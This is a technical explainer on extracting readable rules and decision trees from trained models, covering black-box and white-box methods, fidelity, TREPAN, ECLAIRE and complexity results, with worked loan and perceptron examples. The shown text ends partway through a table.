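# Black-box rule extraction: explaining a model from its inputs and outputs alone

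## What does it mean to extract rules from a model, and what separates black-box from white-box methods?

Rule extraction translates a trained machine-learning model into a form that a person can read, usually a set of if-then rules or a small decision tree. The model being explained, called the target model, may be a neural network that screens loan applications, a program that sorts news articles by author, or any other system that learned from examples to give an output for each input. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first method to 1988. Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, survey 132 methods for neural networks and other kinds of model.

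Neural networks were the original target of rule extraction and are still the usual one. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, explains why a trained network is hard to understand. A single weight is easy to understand, but even the networks of that time had hundreds or thousands of them. The effect of one input often depends on the values of others, and an idea that matters to an expert in the field may be spread across many units, each of which also helps to represent other ideas.

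Craven argues that networks predict better than readable models on some problems, so people use them and look for an explanation afterwards. They may want to check a diagnostic system before trusting it, or to find out what pattern the model has learned from the data. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, adds that an experienced user may be able to tell from the rules where a model trained on limited data will fail. Diederich also cautions that extraction does not prove that a system behaves according to its specification. It gives engineers something to compare with the specification, which Diederich considers about halfway to verification.

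### A loan decision as a tree and as rules

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans, and an analyst has built this decision tree to imitate it:

```
Missed a payment in the past year?
   yes -> Income above 60,000?
             yes -> approve
             no  -> refuse
   no  -> Debt above half of yearly income?
             yes -> refuse
             no  -> approve
```

The three questions are the tree's internal nodes and the four decisions are its leaves. To classify an applicant, one starts at the top and follows the answers down. Each path from the top to a leaf is a rule, that is, an if-then statement giving conditions on the inputs under which the model gives a certain output:

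- If the applicant missed a payment and has an income above 60,000, then approve.
- If the applicant missed a payment and has an income of 60,000 or less, then refuse.
- If the applicant missed no payment and has debt above half of yearly income, then refuse.
- If the applicant missed no payment and has debt of at most half of yearly income, then approve.

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that any decision tree can be converted into rules in this way. Exactly one of a tree's rules applies to each applicant. Rules from other sources can overlap or leave gaps, so they often need an order of priority, or a default answer for cases that no rule covers.

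A surrogate is a readable model built to imitate a target model. Craven wants a surrogate that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". Ciatto and colleagues infer that the extracted description should therefore work as a predictor itself, so that a user can give it the same inputs and expect the same results. But the surrogate is still a separate model, and it may reach those results differently. The tree above may match the bank's network on every applicant even though nothing in the network's arithmetic resembles the tree's first question about missed payments.

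### Fidelity, accuracy and size

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which surrogate and target model agree. Accuracy is the share on which a model gives the true answer. The two come apart easily. Take ten past loans for which the bank now knows whether approval would have been right, and count how the surrogate did on each:

| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the target | 5 | 4 | 9 |
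| Disagrees with the target | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The surrogate's fidelity is 90%, but its accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss. It is useless as a predictor but a rather good description of the bank's network, which also predicts poorly. The network was right on six of the ten loans: the five in the top left cell and the one on which the surrogate disagreed with it. The four loans in the top right cell are the network's mistakes, which the surrogate reproduces in readable form. An auditor would probably look at those first.

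There is a simple relation between the two measures. Surrogate and target can differ in being right or wrong only on inputs where their outputs differ, so on any one set of cases

|accuracy of surrogate − accuracy of target| ≤ 1 − fidelity.

Here the gap and the bound are both 10 percentage points. The bound also means that a surrogate much more accurate than its target describes it badly. For example, a tree that got all ten loans right would agree with this network on only six.

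Fidelity is an average, so it can be high even when the extracted rules fail on all the cases of interest. Diederich reports an example in which the target model detected a certain emotional tone in business news from the Persian Gulf. The model was a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary between classes is fixed by a subset of the training examples. A decision-tree learner extracted rules from 120 articles labeled with the machine's answers. On those same articles, the rules disagreed with the machine only 1.7% of the time. In cross-validation, which tests the learner on articles held back from it, disagreement rose to 13.3%, and the rules got practically all of the eight positive articles wrong. Their fidelity was still nearly 87%, but a single rule that answered "no" to every article would have done better, disagreeing with the machine on only 6.7%.

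A fidelity score also depends on the query distribution, the probability distribution from which the test inputs are drawn. A surrogate that agrees with the bank's network on 90% of last year's applicants may do much better or worse on next year's, so the score means little unless the query distribution is stated. Similarly, a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee from learning theory bounds the disagreement only on inputs from one stated distribution.

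Readability can't be measured directly, so size is used as a proxy. The usual measures are the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule, or the number of internal nodes for a tree. Small size is necessary for readability but not sufficient. Diederich's procedure extracted seven rules from another support vector machine, which was trained to recognise the author of an article. The rules had 17 conditions in all and used nine of 200 available word stems, which is an excellent result by the usual measures. One of them attributes an article to the author if the value for "market" is at most 0.075 and the value for "number" is above 0.1. This rule is short, but it is hard to say what anyone learns from it. Diederich argues more generally that conditions on isolated words have little meaning for a human reader.

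Rules for a whole model differ from an explanation of one output. A refused applicant may only want to know what counted in that one case. LIME, a method from 2016, queries the target model on altered copies of a single input and fits a simple weighted sum to the answers. Anchors, from the same researchers two years later, looks for a rule that keeps the output nearly constant among inputs similar to the one being explained. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, judge such local explanations more faithful than global ones, as one would expect, since they have far less to cover. But local explanations do not show what the bank's network does with applicants in general. Rule extraction, in the sense used since the 1990s, aims to describe the whole model.

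### The 1995 classification

By the mid-1990s there were enough methods to need classifying. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed the scheme that most later surveys follow, and they extended it with Mostefa Golea in 1998. The scheme compares methods on five points.

Rule language, or expressive power, is the form the rules may take. The loan rules above are propositional, meaning they join plain conditions with "and". An m-of-n test holds when at least m of n listed conditions hold, as in "approve if at least two of these are true: income above 60,000, debt at most half of income, no missed payment". Other methods return oblique rules, which compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, or fuzzy rules, which use conditions such as "income is high". The choice of language greatly affects the number of rules needed.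 Using only "and", the two-of-three test takes three rules and a five-of-ten test takes 252.

Rule quality covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training runs of the network classify new cases the same way. Complexity is the computing effort extraction takes. Portability, also called generality, is the range of models to which a method applies. Some methods work only on networks with a special structure or training procedure, and Craven argued that a good method should require neither.

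The field's vocabulary comes from the idea of translucency, the degree to which a method uses the network's interior. Andrews and colleagues distinguished three classes of methods by their translucency.

*Decompositional* methods are the white-box methods of the neural-network literature. They extract rules for each hidden and output unit in terms of the units that feed into it, then combine these into rules from inputs to outputs. Suppose one hidden unit in the bank's network switches on when an applicant has both high debt and a missed payment, and the output is "refuse" whenever that unit is on. A decompositional method finds these two rules and substitutes the first into the second. The result is "if an applicant has high debt and a missed payment, then refuse", which no longer mentions the hidden unit.

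*Pedagogical* methods, now called black-box methods, treat the network as a single object with inputs and outputs. They feed it applicants' data, record its decisions and look for rules that account for those decisions. Feeding the target model one input and recording its output is called a membership query.

*Eclectic* methods combine the black-box and white-box approaches. Under the 1995 definition, quoted by Ras and colleagues, these methods use knowledge of the architecture or weights "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm". For example, an analyst might discover from the weights that the network ignores the applicant's postcode, and then learn a tree by querying the network on the remaining inputs.

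Two of the five points, translucency and portability, are related. A method that uses only outputs makes no assumptions about the network's interior, so a low score on translucency also means a high score on portability.

The black-box approach appeared a year before the classification that includes it. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) proposed treating rule extraction as a learning problem, in which the network labels examples and the rules are learned by generalising from them. Earlier work had treated it as a search. The 1988 method, by Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, already used queries, testing each candidate rule by setting the inputs accordingly and running the network. But it had to go through the candidates, and n yes/no inputs give 3ⁿ possible "and" rules, since each input can appear as true, appear as false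 or be absent. With 20 inputs, that is about 3.5 billion rules. Craven's thesis developed the learning approach into TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree from queries.

The older classes do not exactly match the division between black-box and white-box methods. Craven sorted methods into "global" ones, whose rules relate inputs directly to outputs, and "local" ones, which work unit by unit (elsewhere, "local" refers to explaining a single prediction). El Mekkaoui and colleagues equate Craven's global class with the pedagogical one. But Craven's global methods include Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis, which works out the range of values each unit can take and passes these ranges from layer to layer. This requires access to the weights, so the method is white-box even though its rules relate inputs directly to outputs.

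Recent papers still use the terms "pedagogical" and "decompositional". *Bern2Edge* (2026), a paper on compiling neural networks for small devices, sorts earlier work into these two categories. So does *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), which describes pedagogical methods as efficient and decompositional ones as faithful to the network. This view of the trade-off is common, but it needs evidence before anyone relies on it.

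### Grades of access

Between seeing only decisions and holding the whole model there are intermediate grades. For one applicant to the bank they look like this:

| Access | What the analyst gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | "Refuse" | The decision |
| Labels with probabilities | "Refuse", 0.58 | How close the case was |
| Gradients or activations | The slope of the score for each input, or the value of each hidden unit | Which inputs matter near this case, or what the network computes on the way |
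| Full weights | Every parameter of the model | All of the above, for any input |

The practical difference is often the number of queries needed to learn the same thing. A gradient is a list of slopes, one per input. An analyst who sees exact probabilities can approximate that list for n numerical inputs with n + 1 queries, by changing one input slightly at a time. An analyst who sees only labels learns very little from most small changes, because the answer stays at "refuse".

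Names for the levels of access between black-box and white-box vary. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "grey-box" for limited internal information such as activations or sampling probabilities, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it similarly. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system without its weights. Probabilities are a border case in any scheme. If the bank's software returns 0.58 along with the decision, a black-box method may use that number as an output, but a method that relies on it fails on software that returns only the decision.

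Casper and colleagues classify training data separately, as "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation and source code. In Craven's statement of the task, the analyst has the training data as well as the network. An outsider who can query a model but has never seen its data has to get realistic inputs from somewhere else.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it on any query an outsider could make, so white-box access never gives less information than black-box access to the same system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, accordingly ranks access to weights as strictly stronger than access to probabilities, and access to probabilities as stronger than black-box access. It compares the model to a car that a black-box auditor can crash-test, while an auditor with the weights can also inspect every part. However, a deployed product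 may wrap the model in filters that change its inputs or outputs, and someone who has only the weights cannot reproduce those filters. More information also doesn't guarantee better rules, because a white-box algorithm may use the weights badly and return a worse surrogate than a tree learned from queries.

The case for black-box methods therefore has to rest on effort, availability or generality rather than on information. Even for an analyst who has the weights, a few thousand queries may take less work than a search through every unit. Availability is the plainest reason, because companies withhold weights to protect trade secrets, private data and security, and an analyst who has only an interface must use a black-box method. Black-box methods are also more general. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes, an auditor need not devise a new black-box audit when developers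 change a model's architecture, as long as the types of input and output stay the same. If the bank replaced its neural network with a support vector machine, the procedure that queried the old model would run unchanged on the new one, while a method that works by eliminating hidden units would not apply, because the new model has none.

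## How do white-box methods find rules in the weights, and what does it cost?

A white-box method works out from the weights which inputs must lead to which output. The simplest case is a perceptron, a network with no hidden units. Craven explains the task with a perceptron that has five yes/no inputs, x1 to x5, where "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0. Its output unit has the weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a constant, called the bias, of −9. The output is 1 if the total is above zero, and 0 otherwise:

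6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 + 0·x4 − 4·x5 − 9 > 0

Three rules cover every input for which the output is 1:

- If x1, x2 and x3 are true, then the output is 1.
- If x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false, then the output is 1.
- If x1 and x3 are true and x5 is false, then the output is 1.

The second rule's conditions bring the total to 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. The rule leaves x3 and x4 free, and these add between 0 and 4 (the thesis misprints the upper limit as 6). The total therefore lies between 1 and 5, so the output is always 1. The rule is also as general as possible, because dropping any condition would let in inputs for which the output is 0. The total could fall to 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3 without the condition on x5, to −3 without the condition on x2, and to −5 without the condition on x1.

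The third rule works the same way, because x2 and x3 have the same weight. The first rule holds whether x5 is on or off, because even when x5 subtracts 4, the total is 6 + 4 + 4 − 4 − 9 = 1. Every rule must include x1, since without it the total is at most 4 + 4 − 9 = −1. No rule has to include x4, because its weight is zero.

An analyst who knows the weights of a single unit can check a rule by setting each free input to its least favourable value and doing one addition. With only queries, the analyst would have to try every setting of the free inputs to be certain of the rule. A three-condition rule on 50 inputs leaves 47 free, which makes about 1.4×10¹⁴ settings.

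Saito and Nakano's 1988 method reduced computation by running the network only twice per candidate rule, once with the negated inputs off and once with them on. Craven points out that this test can accept a rule that is too general. For example, if an output requires x2, x3 and x4 all to be false, a search limited to two negated conditions may accept a rule that mentions only x2 and x3.

### How many candidates are there?

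Checking one rule on a perceptron is easy, but with n inputs there are 3ⁿ possible rules to check, because a rule can require each input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. The signs of the weights reduce this number to 2ⁿ by ruling out one of the two requirements for each input. For example, an input with a positive weight can only raise the total, so a rule for output 1 never needs that input to be false.

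Several early methods also limited the number of conditions per rule. With at most k conditions, the number of candidates is

Σ C(n, i)·2ⁱ, for i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n, and 2ⁱ counts the ways to make each of them true or false. If the analyst knows the signs, the factor 2ⁱ drops out.

| Inputs | All combinations | Signs known | At most 3 conditions | At most 3 conditions, signs known |
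|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 131 | 26 |
| 20 | 3.5×10⁹ | 1.0×10⁶ | 9,921 | 1,351 |
| 50 | 7.2×10²³ | 1.1×10¹⁵ | 161,801 | 20,876 |

Limiting the number of conditions per rule makes the search practical, but the search then misses every longer rule. Raising the limit soon requires too much computation, because 50 inputs and up to ten conditions of unknown sign give about 1.2×10¹³ candidate rules.

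The sizes of the weights also help narrow the search. In the perceptron above, x1 has the largest weight but does not guarantee an output of 1 on its own, so no other single condition does either, and the search can skip them all. Craven reports that Sethi and Yoo showed in 1994 that ordering conditions by weight size leaves on the order of 2ⁿ/√n candidates, which is still exponential. No method that lists every rule can avoid this in general, because there may be that many rules. For example, a unit that switches on when at least 25 of 50 equally weighted inputs are true has about 1.3×10¹⁴ shortest "and" rules.

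### Grouping weights into m-of-n tests

That last unit has a very short description if the rule language allows m-of-n tests. Towell and Shavlik's method of 1993 looks for such descriptions by grouping weights of similar size. The perceptron shows why this works. Subtracting 4 when x5 is true comes to the same as adding 4 when x5 is false and subtracting 4 in every case. The total is therefore

6·x1 + 4·(number of true statements among "x2 is true", "x3 is true" and "x5 is false") − 13.

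If x1 is true, two of the three statements are enough (6 + 8 − 13 = 1). If x1 is false, even all three are not enough (12 − 13 = −1). The three earlier rules can therefore be replaced by a single rule that the output is 1 if x1 is true and at least two of the three statements hold. The search now only has to find how many members of each group are needed, instead of running over individual inputs.

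The method assumes that a trained network's weights fall into groups. Towell and Shavlik first used it on networks whose starting weights came from an expert's rules. Those weights start out in groups, and in experiments they stayed fairly well grouped during training. For ordinary networks, Craven and Shavlik changed the training procedure to pull weights together.

### From one unit to a whole network

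The shortcut with signs no longer works for a network with hidden units, because an input may raise one hidden unit and lower another, so its overall effect can depend on the other inputs. But within each unit, every incoming weight still has a fixed sign. Unit-by-unit extraction, the decompositional approach from the loan example, uses this by treating each unit as a perceptron.

These methods have to assume that every unit is practically either on or off. This was plausible for some networks of the 1990s, whose units used S-shaped (sigmoid) curves that flatten out near 0 and 1. But units in trained networks often take values in between. Suppose an output unit switches on when two hidden units add up to more than 1.5, and for some applicant both have the value 0.6. The sum is 1.2, so the output stays off. An extraction method that rounds both hidden units to "on" gets a sum of 2 and produces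 a false rule. Craven adds that the assumption is often poor for output units too, especially when there are several classes and the network's answer is the one with the highest output.

Every unit also gets its own rules, so a larger network gets a longer description even if it computes nothing more complicated. Substituting one unit's rules into another's can multiply the number of rules. If a rule has three conditions on hidden units and each condition can be satisfied in ten ways, substitution produces up to 1,000 rules about the inputs.

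Some researchers train the network so that the assumptions behind extraction hold. Blasig's 1994 method pushes every weight towards −6, 0 or 6 and every bias towards an odd multiple of 3, so that each unit translates directly into one rule. Recent work takes a similar approach. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), the network is itself a logical formula, which one can read off exactly if every unit meets a certain condition. *Bern2Edge* uses units whose curves are learned polynomials and derives its rules from the shapes of those curves.

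Craven's objection to the early methods of this kind also applies to the new ones. A network with a special structure or training procedure will probably generalise differently from a standard one. If the standard network predicts better, the analyst has explained a different model from the one people want to use. This matters less to someone designing a system, who can choose its form, but an auditor who has to explain an existing model can't use these methods.

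### Passing ranges through the network

Gallant's 1993 method also tests a rule on the whole network at once, without rounding any unit. It fixes the inputs named in the rule and lets all others range over their possible values. It computes the lowest and highest values that each hidden unit could take, then uses these ranges to compute the ranges in the next layer, and so on up to the output. If even the lowest possible output is above the threshold, the rule is valid. Unlike a test on a sample of inputs, this method is guaranteed never to accept a false rule.

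But Gallant's method may fail to confirm a true rule, because it assumes that the hidden units vary independently. Suppose two hidden units, h1 and h2, both copy the same free input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output unit computes h1 − h2 + 0.5. The copies cancel, so the output is always 0.5. The method uses only the fact that each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so it allows for h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, or the reverse, and computes a range from −0.5 to 1.5.

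Thrun's validity interval analysis (1995) improves on this by passing ranges backwards as well as forwards. It computes the ranges by linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. In the example, assume that the output is zero or less. Then h1 is at most 0.5 and h2 is at least 0.5. Since both copy the same input, that input must be exactly 0.5. The output is then 0.5, which contradicts the assumption, so the rule is valid.

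Even with backward passes, Thrun's method may miss a broad rule and return narrower ones, because it treats the units in a layer as independent. Craven considered it perhaps the most general method of its time, since it requires only that units have continuous and monotonic activation functions, but it had no efficient way to search for candidate rules. By contrast, Alexander and Mozer's method, published the same year, finds the best m-of-n test for a unit with n inputs by comparing only about n² templates, but it works only for sigmoid units and inputs with discrete values.

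### Learning rules from recorded activations

Deep networks, which have several hidden layers, make the multiplication of rules much worse. DeepRED, a method from 2016, starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. It learns decision trees that describe each layer in terms of the one before, and replaces every condition in every rule separately. The rules can therefore multiply at each layer. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, describe its running time as exponential and propose a method called ECLAIRE to avoid this. It has four steps:

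1. Run all training examples through the network. Record the activations (the values of the units) in each hidden layer, and the network's final answer.
2. For each hidden layer, learn rules that predict the answer from that layer's activations. A typical rule might be "if unit 3 is above 0.7 and unit 8 is at most 0.2, then refuse".
3. For each of these rules, mark every training example as meeting its conditions or not. Then learn a new set of rules that predicts this mark from the original inputs.
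4. Put the new rules from all layers together. To classify a case, take a majority vote among the rules that apply to it.

Step 3 replaces all the conditions of a rule at once with conditions on the inputs, skipping the layers between. If one hidden-layer rule turns into 5 rules and another into 8, the total is 13. When the tree learner C5.0 produces the rules, the running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training examples and m the size of the largest layer. This bound doubles if the number of layers doubles and grows eightfold if the number of examples does.

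In a test with artificial data, ECLAIRE was much faster than an improved version of DeepRED and returned far fewer rules. Each example had ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the right answer depended on whether the first two rounded to different values. The network had three hidden layers with a total of 112 units. ECLAIRE took 4 seconds on average and returned 87 rules, while the improved DeepRED took 391 seconds and returned about 9,150.

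On bigger problems, ECLAIRE's rule sets also become too large to read. For a particle-physics network with five hidden layers and 130,065 training examples, extraction took 49 minutes on a laptop and gave about 1,485 rules with nearly six conditions each. Using half the training data roughly halved both the time and the number of rules, and lowered fidelity by at most half a percentage point. The method also needs tuning for each task, and it had trouble with a network that recognises 26 letters. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that with so many classes, each hidden-layer rule applies to too few examples for step 3 to work well.

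ECLAIRE uses only the network's activations on a set of examples, not its weights. It generalises from those examples much as a black-box learner does. Unlike the rules that Gallant's test accepts, its rules are therefore not guaranteed to hold for other inputs.

The same is true of NeSyFOLD, a method for image networks that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reviews. These networks contain filters, each of which responds to some visual pattern anywhere in the picture. NeSyFOLD records, in a table of ones and zeros, which filters in the last filter layer respond to each training image, then learns rules from the table. A special training procedure often makes the rule set more than 60% smaller with no loss of accuracy or fidelity. The rules' conditions refer to filters rather than pixels, which is sensible for images, but a reader can understand them only if each filter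 stands for something recognisable.

### Exact conversion

Other methods use the weights of a deep network and reproduce its answers exactly. They rely on the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). For any fixed set of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of its inputs.

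Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, apply this to categorical inputs, such as colours or sizes. Their example is a small network with two hidden ReLU units that classifies a tomato as ripe or not from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). After simplification, the first unit computes 3·red + (medium or big) − 3 and the second computes red + (medium or big) − 1, where each term is 1 if true and 0 if false. The network outputs "ripe" if the two units' outputs add up to at least 1.

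| Tomato | First unit | Second unit | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, medium or big | 1 | 1 | 2 | Ripe |
| Red, small | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not ripe |
| Yellow, any size | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not ripe |

NN2Rules builds such a description automatically. For each unit in the first layer, it lists the combinations of categories that switch the unit on or off, along with the weighted sum the unit computes for each. For a unit in a later layer, it combines the lists of the units that feed into it. With p lists of r rules each, there could be rᵖ combinations to try. The algorithm avoids trying them all by listing the features in the same order in every rule. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, which is quick to check in sorted lists. But the fixed order can split one broad rule into many narrow ones.

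The resulting rules agree with the network on every input, but there can be many of them. Lal and Mithal got 12,802 rules for the positive answer from a network that predicts income from census data and has only nine hidden units. The training data contained just 1,793 different positive cases, so a list of those cases would have been a seventh as long. They also tried keeping only the 553 rules that applied to at least one training example, but this shorter list no longer matches the network on every input. The method also requires sorting numerical inputs into ranges beforehand.

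Exact conversion into a tree has no need of categories. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, give the tree one level for each hidden unit, with a test of whether that unit is on. They illustrate it with a network for "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One such network has a first hidden unit that computes x1 − x2, a second that computes x2 − x1, and an output that adds the two. Its tree is:

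```
x1 - x2 > 0?
   yes -> x2 - x1 > 0?
             yes -> impossible
             no  -> output x1 - x2
   no  -> x2 - x1 > 0?
             yes -> output x2 - x1
             no  -> output 0
```

The algorithm removes the first leaf because x1 can't be both larger and smaller than x2. The other three leaves describe the network perfectly.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every ReLU network without loops has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind, and describes finding and storing all the regions as a challenge. A tree with one level per hidden unit has up to 2ⁿ leaves for n units, or about 5×10³³ for the 112-unit network in the ECLAIRE test. Removing contradictory branches helps most when there are few inputs. A single layer of 64 units on two inputs produces at most 2,081 regions, because 64 straight lines can't cut a plane into more pieces than that. This maximum rises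 steeply with more inputs. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) saves further tests for networks that choose among a few actions by turning a region into a leaf when only one action can be chosen there.

Even a tree of manageable size may be hard to read, because each test compares a weighted sum of the inputs, possibly all of them, with a threshold. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) extend exact conversion to image networks with filters and to recurrent networks, which process sequences. They acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand, and instead use them to compute how much each input matters. They also warn that the method may not scale to image tasks. If a network's units have smooth curves, the conversion has to approximate them with straight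 pieces, which makes the result inexact and can greatly increase the number of regions.

The leaves contain formulas such as "output x1 − x2" because fixed limits cannot fully determine an output that varies. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) considers rules that only set such limits, like "if x1 is above 2, then the output is between 0 and 1", and proves that no finite set of them can fully determine a ReLU network's numerical output unless that output is constant. Wherever the output varies, one can shift it slightly within a small region without breaking any rule. The theorem does not rule out a finite description of a network's yes/no decisions, which exact trees provide.

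### Why exact answers are hard in general

Complexity theory gives reasons to doubt that a cleverer algorithm could avoid all this growth. An algorithm is called fast here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. A yes/no problem is co-NP-complete if its "no" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly, such as a counterexample, and it is at least as hard as every other problem of that kind. Most computer scientists believe that neither NP-hard nor co-NP-complete problems have fast algorithms.

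Wurm shows that deciding whether a given set of rules holds for a given ReLU network is co-NP-complete. This applies to plain rules with fixed ranges, oblique rules, m-of-n rules, and rules under which an output can only rise as certain inputs rise. The proof turns a logical puzzle into a network whose output reaches 1 only at a solution. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast rule checker would also solve such puzzles quickly. Showing that a rule fails is easy given the right on/off pattern of the units, because finding an input that breaks the rule then only requires solving linear inequalities.

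Some questions about a rule set are hard even without a network to compare it against. Wurm proves that, for plain, oblique and m-of-n rules, deciding whether some ReLU network could satisfy every rule in a set is at least as hard as any problem in co-NP. The same is true of deciding whether the rules determine the output for every input.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare kinds of model by how hard it is to explain a single prediction. One of their questions is whether some of an input's values are enough to fix the output. In the perceptron above, "x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false" is enough for any input that meets these conditions. This amounts to checking a rule, and the results for yes/no inputs fit the history of the field rather well:

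| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | ReLU network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these conditions fix the output? | Fast | Fast | co-NP-complete |
| Do k or fewer conditions suffice for this input? | NP-complete | Fast | Probably harder than NP-complete |
| How many inputs meeting these conditions get output 1? | Fast | NP-hard | NP-hard |

(NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable proofs.) The first row shows why unit-by-unit extraction is appealing, since it only checks rules on perceptrons. Using a shallow network doesn't avoid the hardness, because the hardness results already hold for a small, fixed number of layers.

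Other kinds of model present the same difficulty. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) studies nine questions that a user might ask about a yes/no classifier, such as whether a certain input ever affects the decision, whether raising an applicant's income could ever turn an approval into a refusal, and what the smallest change is that would reverse a decision. All nine have fast algorithms for decision trees but are NP-hard for random forests and boosted trees (which combine the votes of many trees), for two kinds of neural network, and for ordinary rule sets and ordered lists of rules.

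This result favours using a tree as the surrogate. A thousand extracted rules may be as hard to analyse exactly as the network they came from, while a tree allows quick answers to all nine questions. The time needed grows with the size of the tree, however, so an exact tree with 10³³ leaves would be too large to analyse.

These are all worst-case results for exact answers. They do not show that a particular bank's network is hard to analyse, and they do not rule out a fast method whose rules are right on most inputs. They also apply to black-box methods, because a fast algorithm that checked rules exactly from queries alone would also work for someone with the weights.

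## How can rules be learned from a model's answers alone?

In 1994, Craven and Shavlik treated rule extraction as a learning problem instead of a search problem. An ordinary learner has only the examples it is given, but theirs could make up a new input at any time, such as an invented loan applicant, and run the network to label it. The labels are the network's answers rather than the truth, so a rule that reproduces one of the network's mistakes counts as correct.

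The 1994 method was more efficient than conventional searches, but it relied on subset queries. A subset query checks whether the network puts every input in a region, such as all applicants with high debt and a missed payment, in a given class. Answering one requires solving the rule-checking problem, which is hard for networks with hidden layers.

TREPAN, the successor to this method, uses only membership queries. Craven gives three reasons: they take less computation, they work on almost any kind of model, and the available ways of answering subset queries might confirm only rules that are too narrow.

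TREPAN also returns a tree instead of a set of rules. As a rule set grows, it becomes harder to tell which inputs no rule covers yet. A tree gives an answer for every input from the start, so the algorithm only has to find where the tree is wrong.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN needs the target model, the model's training data and a limit on the size of the tree. It works as follows:

1. Run the target model on every training example and record its answers as labels. Start with a tree that is a single leaf, which gives the most common answer.
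2. Choose the leaf where further tests could raise fidelity the most.
3. Collect the training examples that reach this leaf. If there are too few, make up more inputs that would reach it, and query the target model on them.
4. Find the single condition that best separates the model's different answers.
5. Try to improve this condition by widening it into an m-of-n test.
6. Replace the leaf with the test and two new leaves, one for each outcome. Return to step 2, unless the tree has reached its size limit or every leaf is finished.

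For step 2, TREPAN gives each leaf the score

reach × (1 − fidelity).

A leaf's reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at it, and its fidelity is the share of those inputs on which its answer matches the model's. Reach multiplied by (1 − fidelity) is the share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf and get an answer different from the model's. Further tests below the leaf can raise the whole tree's fidelity by at most this amount.

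Suppose TREPAN is imitating the bank's network and has so far found one test (all numbers in this example are invented):

```
Missed a payment in the past year?
   yes -> refuse
   no  -> approve
```

| Leaf | Reach | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.060 |
| No missed payment | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.105 |

The tree agrees with the network on 83.5% of applicants. TREPAN now expands the leaf for applicants with no missed payment. Fidelity is higher there, but so many applicants reach this leaf that it accounts for most of the disagreements.

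The training data contains 140 applicants with no missed payment. If the analyst requires at least 1,000 cases per test, TREPAN generates another 860 such applicants and queries the network on them. The network approves 850 of the 1,000 and refuses 150.

TREPAN compares possible tests by information gain, which measures how much a test reduces the mixture of answers. If the network refuses a share p of a group, the mixture is

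H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

This is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if they are evenly split. The gain is the value of H before the test minus the average of H over the two groups after it, weighted by their size. Here H(0.15) = 0.61 before the test, and three of the candidates do as follows:

| Test | Refused if the condition holds | Refused if not | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
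| Debt above half of yearly income | 112 of 200 | 38 of 800 | 0.19 |
| Income of 60,000 or less | 138 of 600 | 12 of 400 | 0.07 |
| Less than a year in current job | 52 of 100 | 98 of 900 | 0.06 |

The debt condition is the best single test. TREPAN then tries to widen it by adding another condition, either keeping the required number of conditions the same or raising it by one:

| Test | Refused if the test holds | Refused if not | Gain |
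|---|---|---|---|
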